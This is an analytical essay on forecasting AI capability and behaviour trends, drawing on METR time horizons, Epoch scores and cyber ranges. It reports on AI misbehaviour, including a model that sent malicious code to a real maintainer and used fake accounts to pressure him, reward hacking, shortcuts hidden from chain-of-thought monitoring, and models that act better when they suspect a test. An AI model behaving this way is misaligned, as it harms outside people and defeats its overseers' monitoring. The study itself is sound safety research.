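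Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, up from the previous record of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A new statistical method also gives the probability that one model is more capable than another. GPT-6 Astra was 99% likely to be more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 but only 72% likely to be more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, so the order of the leading models is often uncertain.

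METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses human working time as its scale. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a logistic curve for each AI model, which can be written as

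ln(p / (1 − p)) = β log₂(h / t)

where t is the human time for a task, p is the model's chance of success, h is the 50% horizon and β is the drop in log-odds each time the task length doubles. If h is 8 hours and β is 0.6, the model completes 65% of 4-hour tasks and 35% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is about 1.6 hours. The horizon measures a task's difficulty for people, not how long the AI model works on it.

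From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented an updated evaluation in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a horizon of 40 hours would grow to about 400 hours in a year, compared with about 130 hours at the older rate.

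### What the units mean

A kelvin of warming is the same amount anywhere on the scale, but AI capability has no comparable unit. Gregory Lewis (2026) makes this comparison in *General capability* and argues that claims about exponential progress or a "big leap" need a scale on which each step means the same improvement. A trend that is a straight line on one scale could curve upwards or flatten on another.

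In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who extrapolates from the period when models were moving through the easier range will overestimate later progress.

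The growth rate is more reliable than any single time horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, whereas a plausible systematic error in the human completion times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that factor is the same for every model, the error shifts the whole trend up or down without changing the growth rate.

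Errors that grow with task length are more serious because they change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks. Cheating is another possible source of error. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites a review of tasks longer than eight hours in which METR judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate, meaning that the model passed without properly doing the task. Such runs inflate the horizons of the strongest models most.

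### Predictors that disagree

A third measure of progress is pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. OpenAI published the loss for 13 of its models, measured on the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

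Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on a METR research note, states that neither the Epoch index nor a similar index from METR shows a matching break. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long written reasoning. Improving that skill can raise benchmark scores while barely changing the loss. Techkoll also quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who wrote that large-scale reinforcement learning had greatly increased capability but hardly affected the loss.

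Subtropical clouds are one contribution to ECS, and their relationship with total ECS changed in CMIP6 once models also began to differ in their Southern Ocean clouds. Pretraining loss may likewise track one contribution to capability. If so, its relationship with overall capability will change whenever another contribution starts to vary.

Pooling scores from different companies can hide a similar change. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a page of short posts begun in 2024) that growth in the highest Epoch score roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. The acceleration came from OpenAI, which held the lead for a while afterwards. Growth in the scores of Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025.

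METR estimated that Anthropic's rate of progress had increased 1.9-fold. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI assistance with research had probably caused much of the increase, but had no decisive evidence. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic merely got the same speedup from reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

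The two explanations fit the same data but lead to different forecasts. If better training caused a single change in the rate of progress, the new rate may continue, but if AI assistance caused it, progress could keep accelerating as the assistants improve. Evidence about how the companies do their research might show which explanation is right, whereas more precise scores for past models would not help.

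### Safety measures and general capability

Safety can correlate with capability in the same way. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) compared safety benchmarks with general capability across dozens of models and found that many of the benchmarks correlated strongly with both capability and training compute. A company could therefore train a more capable model and present the resulting rise in safety scores as progress in safety, which the title calls safetywashing. They propose that safety research concentrate on goals that can be separated from general capability.

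If a safety score has a correlation of 0.9 with capability, capability explains 81% of its variance, and forecasters can predict the next model's score fairly easily. But such a score adds little information about safety beyond the capability score. A safety measure unrelated to capability would be more informative about a new model, though forecasters could not predict it from a capability trend.

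To keep models safe, developers can monitor the reasoning they write down (their "chain of thought", or CoT), so developers want to know how much models can do without it. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures this on 43 benchmarks. Models such as GPT-5.5 had a 50% success rate on questions that take people about three minutes. This time horizon has doubled roughly every year since 2019, and three more doublings would bring it to 24 minutes. It has grown more slowly than METR's ordinary time horizon, which suggests that models still need written reasoning for their longest tasks.

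It is harder to establish whether misbehaviour itself rises or falls with capability. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at respecting the limits of a task, but Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that outside testers found it went beyond those limits. Both can be true, because a model may overstep less often but do more damage when it does. Two models from one company are also too few to establish a trend. Even a steady decline in observed misbehaviour could be misleading if stronger models more often recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

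### How the forecasts turned out

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts of AI progress with 18 months of results. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events) and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The table gives some of the forecasts, including two of Todd's own.

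| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
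| AI solves an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem (median of AI researchers) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd gives two reasons for having been too cautious. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, which then continued. Todd also misjudged how steady progress looks in percentages, where a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. These two rises are also about the same size in log-odds, which the scaling law uses.

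Other forecasts did better. In a survey covered in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts were too low for OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, where the forecast was 60% and the result 72.6%, and for the hacking benchmark Cybench, where the median was 20 percentage points below the result. Progress can also be slower than forecast. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid development.

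Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 was above the trend Epoch had fitted to reasoning models released before GPT-6 Astra. In September 2026 Epoch estimated that scores were growing by about 14 points a year, so the five points between the two records equal about four months of progress. Bogaart and colleagues called the score "just one data point". One model above the line could mean that progress is accelerating, or it could be ordinary scatter around the trend.

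Extrapolations look much less cautious when the target is everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that, at 80% reliability, the time horizons forecasters extrapolated from the Epoch index were 33 times as long as the ones OpenAI measured on its own research work and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios show how much depends on the choice of Y, but they reflect differences between tasks as well as forecasting error, because METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly have answers that a computer can check, while work inside a company is messier.

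*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. A forecaster can therefore underestimate models' benchmark scores while overestimating their practical work.

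### The cyber range that fell at once

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks on simulated company networks, called cyber ranges. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an earlier 32-step range, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Because AISI counted the steps each model completed, it could see models getting closer to the end before any of them reached it.

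AISI then built Zero Energy, a much harder range with stronger defences and no intentional way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while both newer models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, succeeded in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the totals as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The range took five months to build, and AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it "to hold for a lot longer".

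GPT-5.6 Sol's failures gave little warning because a score of zero doesn't show how close a model came to succeeding. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a large but less abrupt improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on hacking challenges grouped by difficulty. Success rose from 14% to 63% on the easy ones, from 15% to 30% on the medium ones and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any in the most difficult group.

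When an attack has many steps, gradual improvement at each step can cause a sudden rise in the share of attacks that succeed. Suppose an attack has 30 steps and a single failure ends it. A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes about 0.12% of attacks. At 95% per step it completes 21%, and at 99.5% it completes 86%. Real models can retry failed steps, so these figures only illustrate the effect. A forecaster who tracked success at individual steps would foresee the rise sooner than one who counted completed attacks.

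Even a well-measured trend may not predict the next jump in ability. AISI estimated how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind the leading models in hacking ability, and found a narrower gap than the 6 to 10 months it had found in 2025. But it cautioned that this result did not predict whether open models would repeat the more recent jumps by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

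## Testing an AI trend before relying on it

AISI's caution applies even more to trends in behaviour, such as how often models cheat or exceed the limits of a task. Developers usually keep a capability trend going because they want capability to rise, but they change their training when misbehaviour doesn't fall, so a behaviour trend across current models may end with the next one. The tests that climate scientists use on emergent constraints can help forecasters decide which AI trends to rely on.

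Much of the evidence concerns reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring of a task instead of doing the task.

### Many scores from few models

Caldwell and colleagues searched 41,741 fields across 28 climate models. AI researchers compare far fewer quantities, but often across fewer than ten models. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) measured how often seven models satisfied the literal terms of a task while defeating its purpose, in eight environments. Across seven independent models, two unrelated quantities have a 5% chance of a correlation beyond ±0.75. But these seven models came from only four developers, and if each developer counts as a single point, there is a 5% chance of a correlation beyond ±0.95.

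Eight environments form 28 pairs, so even if none were related, one or two pairs would pass a 5% significance test by chance. This number grows as more environments or benchmarks are compared. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a tracker from the safety company Gray Swan that runs leading models on 17 safety benchmarks. These form 136 pairs, about seven of which would pass by chance.

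Companies release AI models one after another, and most scores rise over time, so most scores correlate with each other. A single generation of climate models largely avoids this problem. Two quantities that each have a correlation of 0.8 with release date, and are otherwise unrelated, will have a correlation of 0.64 with each other, which is significant at the 5% level with as few as ten models. Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing models released at about the same time, or by subtracting the trend over time from both quantities.

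Testing each model more often would not solve any of these problems. Gray Swan's reward-hacking test has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times, for roughly 125 runs per model. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of them, or about one run. The Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) gives a rate of 4.1%, or about five runs, for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. A difference of four runs could easily be due to chance. More runs would show which of these models cheats less, but they would not add points to a plot of cheating against capability.

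### How independent the models are

AI developers train their models on much of the same public text. A company's successive models also share code, data and training methods, and some are versions of a single base model. Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, can pass on behaviors both within and across model families.

MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a case at OpenAI in which some models learned in training to mention creatures, and the company then used their outputs to fine-tune new models. Several models ended up fixated on creatures. A researcher who counted each model as a separate observation would have overestimated the evidence for a trend, because the habit had a single origin.

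Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* to measure how similar the models were. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has three wrong options, independent wrong guesses would match a third of the time. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, which may explain part of the agreement. Models with the same developer or architecture made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across different developers and architectures. A long list of the most capable models, which forecasters care about most, may therefore contain less independent evidence than its length suggests.

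Dependence between models can also create a misleading trend. In Gray Swan's test, the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of scenarios. If the two companies with the most capable models also train hardest against cheating, cheating would fall as capability rises across the whole set, even if greater capability had no effect on it. A forecaster can check for this by looking for the same trend within each developer's models.

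### What would tie behaviour to capability

A trend is more likely to continue if there is a reason for the behaviour to change with capability. The most detailed evidence comes from an accident in July 2026, when UK AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a simulated network while also allowing it to use the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that this caused no real-world harm.

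Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether other models would do the same. They built 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a permitted target, and recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They also read the models' reasoning to find out why the others stopped.

| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for stopping |
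|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

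The models' reasons for stopping suggest a mechanism. If only practical obstacles stop a model, a more capable model will overcome more of them and attack more often. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain the rise in attacks from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 and across the three OpenAI models. It fits the OpenAI models less well, because GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra mostly cited scope or harm.

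A simple way to write the mechanism is

attack rate = willingness × ability

where willingness is the share of challenges in which the model would attack if it could, and ability is the share of those attacks it can carry out. Suppose, with invented figures, that willingness is 80% and ability is 10%. The model attacks in 8% of challenges. A stronger model with the same willingness and an ability of 75% attacks in 60%. If new training then cuts willingness to 0.4%, the rate falls to 0.3%, although the model is as able as before.

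Attacks therefore follow capability only while willingness stays about the same. The temperature variability constraint depended on a similar assumption, that the forcing ratio did not vary with climate sensitivity. Developers deliberately change willingness, so a forecaster needs to know how the next model's training will differ. Companies seldom publish that in advance.

The evidence for a mechanism behind evaluation awareness is more direct. OpenAI studied o3 and newer models during reinforcement learning meant to improve their capabilities. As training went on, the models reasoned more about how a task would be graded or supervised. They did so in games and capability tests as well as in alignment tests, which check whether a model reliably acts as its developers intend. Because the change occurred within a training run, differences between companies cannot explain it. The study resembles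 experiments in which climate scientists vary one model's constants, and it is limited in the same way, because a different training method might not have the same effect. But while companies keep training models this way, there is good reason to expect awareness to increase.

### Predictions that met the next model

Capability relationships have passed some demanding retests, including the one by Ruan and colleagues. Relationships between capability and behaviour have a worse record.

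In AISI's test, the attack rate rose from 8% for Opus 4.8 to 60% for Mythos 5. Another increase of the same size in log-odds would have put the next model at about 96%, but Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3% of runs. Two points are a poor basis for any forecast, but a longer series would not have revealed a change in training either. The OpenAI models' attack rates rose in the same test, so the two companies' rates are now moving in opposite directions.

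Another relationship failed within four days. The blogger peralice had just written that models often keep cheating even when they are obviously in a test. In one environment, Claude Fable 5.1 took a forbidden shortcut in 57% of runs, and in 53% when told in the prompt that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Anthropic then released Fable 5.2, whose rate dropped from 34% to 7% with the same statement (peralice, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). peralice calls the result tentative because it comes from only a couple of days' work on one environment.

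The gap between what models say and what they do has lasted longer. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) found that models which cheated on tasks disavowed cheating when asked about it. In one set of results that MIRI reproduces, the rate of reward hacking was still 80% after a request not to cheat was added. More than a year later, Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar gap when they replayed the Mythos 5 incident in simulation. Six of seven models frequently continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked directly, that it would harm real people. The size of the gap depended on how the question was worded.

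This pattern has now appeared in two generations, in different tasks and in models from more than one company, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. It also means that a model's answers about its own conduct poorly predict what it will do, and a survey of such answers would have made most of the models in the replay look safe.

### When a score stops measuring the same thing

The warming record may not indicate the same thing about climate sensitivity on Earth as it does in climate models. Similarly, a score can measure different things in different AI models, sometimes because training itself changes what it measures.

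Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google that accidentally penalised a model for shortcuts it discussed in its written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's safety report. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, and signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26% over its course. In a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in open discussion.

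The model's written reasoning was a fair measure of its behaviour before training but a poor one afterwards, so a trend in that reasoning could be misleading. If the model takes 100 shortcuts at the start, it mentions about 89 of them. If the 26% increase applies to the shortcuts themselves, it takes 126 at the end and mentions about 80. Counting only the mentioned shortcuts would show a 10% fall, even though the true number rose by 26%. Counting words associated with cheating would show a much larger apparent improvement.

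In AISI's results, the newer Anthropic models attacked far less than Mythos 5 but suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, although it identified the test's purpose in 45% of cases when researchers asked afterwards. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or awareness explains the improvement.

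The measured rate mixes two kinds of run:

measured rate = a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₂

where a is the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, r₁ is its rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and r₂ is its rate in the others. If a model suspects a test 90% of the time and never misbehaves when it does, a measured rate of 1% means that r₂ is 10%. The rate in ordinary use, where suspicion is presumably rarer, could be much closer to 10% than to 1%. Both r₁ and r₂ may have improved, of course, but the measured rate alone can't show that.

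Fable 5.2's cheating rate was 1.7 times lower than Fable 5.1's without the statement about a benchmark, and 7.6 times lower with it. Both comparisons suggest an improvement, but a forecaster who extrapolated the larger one would expect cheating to disappear far sooner than one who extrapolated the smaller. Across peralice's whole benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although the two seemed to lie, overclaim and exploit weak grading to a similar extent.

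OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its safety report on the models it released in November, records more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor. This makes the new model's rate of 0.8% in Gray Swan's test, the lowest of any model, harder to interpret. It also makes the two Astra models harder to compare. If both misbehaved equally often in a test but the newer one more often suspected it was being tested, the newer one could behave worse when it didn't suspect a test.

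Suspicion can also raise an attack rate, because a model that believes its surroundings are simulated may attack on the assumption that nobody can be harmed. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of AISI's runs that its tool results were fabricated. Its attack rate of 32% may therefore be higher than it would be in a real challenge, although the attacks still broke the rules of the task.

This may help explain why two tests contradict each other. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a test of whether models go beyond the scope of a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. In AISI's test, the rates were 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. Each test measures something real, but a forecaster who used only one would see a rise or a fall depending on which test they chose.

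Cheating can distort the capability score as well. NIST, the US standards agency, explains that models can exploit loopholes in evaluations, and AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Suppose two models can each solve 60% of the tasks honestly, but one also passes a quarter of the remaining tasks by cheating, so it scores 70% and looks more capable. Across many such models, cheating would correlate with measured capability even if it had nothing to do with true capability. Before plotting cheating against capability, researchers need to remove the illegitimate successes or measure the two on separate tasks.

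### Advantages and handicaps compared with climate science

AI researchers can run experiments that climate scientists cannot, such as putting an AI model back into the same situation hundreds of times and changing one detail. Järviniemi and colleagues did this with the record of the Mythos 5 incident, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With more information, the model more often answered correctly that an attack would harm someone, yet it continued the attack in every run they observed. Even with an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. A correlation across models could not have separated the effect of the model's information from the effects of other differences between models.

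Developers can also alter the training, as Google's two runs show, and they can make the test more like the behaviour they want to predict. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misbehaviour based on simulated use of the model in the company's own coding work. This resembles the snow constraint, where the predictor and the target were nearly the same process. Developers can compare such forecasts with actual use within months, so a company that publishes them builds a record that others can judge.

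AI researchers also face considerable handicaps. Because energy is conserved, climate researchers could derive a relationship between temperature variability and ECS before they looked at any models. No comparable law connects an AI model's capability to its honesty or its respect for limits. The product of willingness and ability is only a way of organising the evidence, because nothing determines how willingness will change.

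AI developers also routinely work to improve the quantities that forecasters measure, including published scores. Williamson and colleagues worried that climate modellers might adjust their models to match published constraints, but had not found a case by 2020. OpenAI designed its scope test after a security incident in which its models had gone beyond their task, and then released a model that scored 0%. A responsible company should try to make such improvements. But if the model's training included similar tasks, the score is weaker evidence about situations that differ from the test, and outsiders need a test that the developer did not use.

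Researchers who trust trends can point to capabilities, where Ruan and colleagues' predictions succeeded and most of the forecasts Todd reviewed were too cautious. Those who expect trends to break have better evidence from model behaviour. peralice expected any claim about what current models can't do to become false eventually, and was surprised only by the speed. Järviniemi and colleagues combine the two views. They warn that unsanctioned actions could become more frequent if developers leave the underlying problems unsolved, and they do not assume that the recent decline will continue.

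A forecaster can reasonably extend a capability trend by one model generation if the trend has already predicted held-out models and the main training method has not changed. A low measured rate of misbehaviour deserves more doubt than a high one, because the model may have suspected a test or left its shortcuts out of its reasoning. A high rate can also mislead if the model believed that nothing was real, but Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators still treat it as important evidence of an alignment failure. Mythos 5 called its targets simulated while attacking a real person, and some models have described their surroundings as a simulation even in ordinary use.
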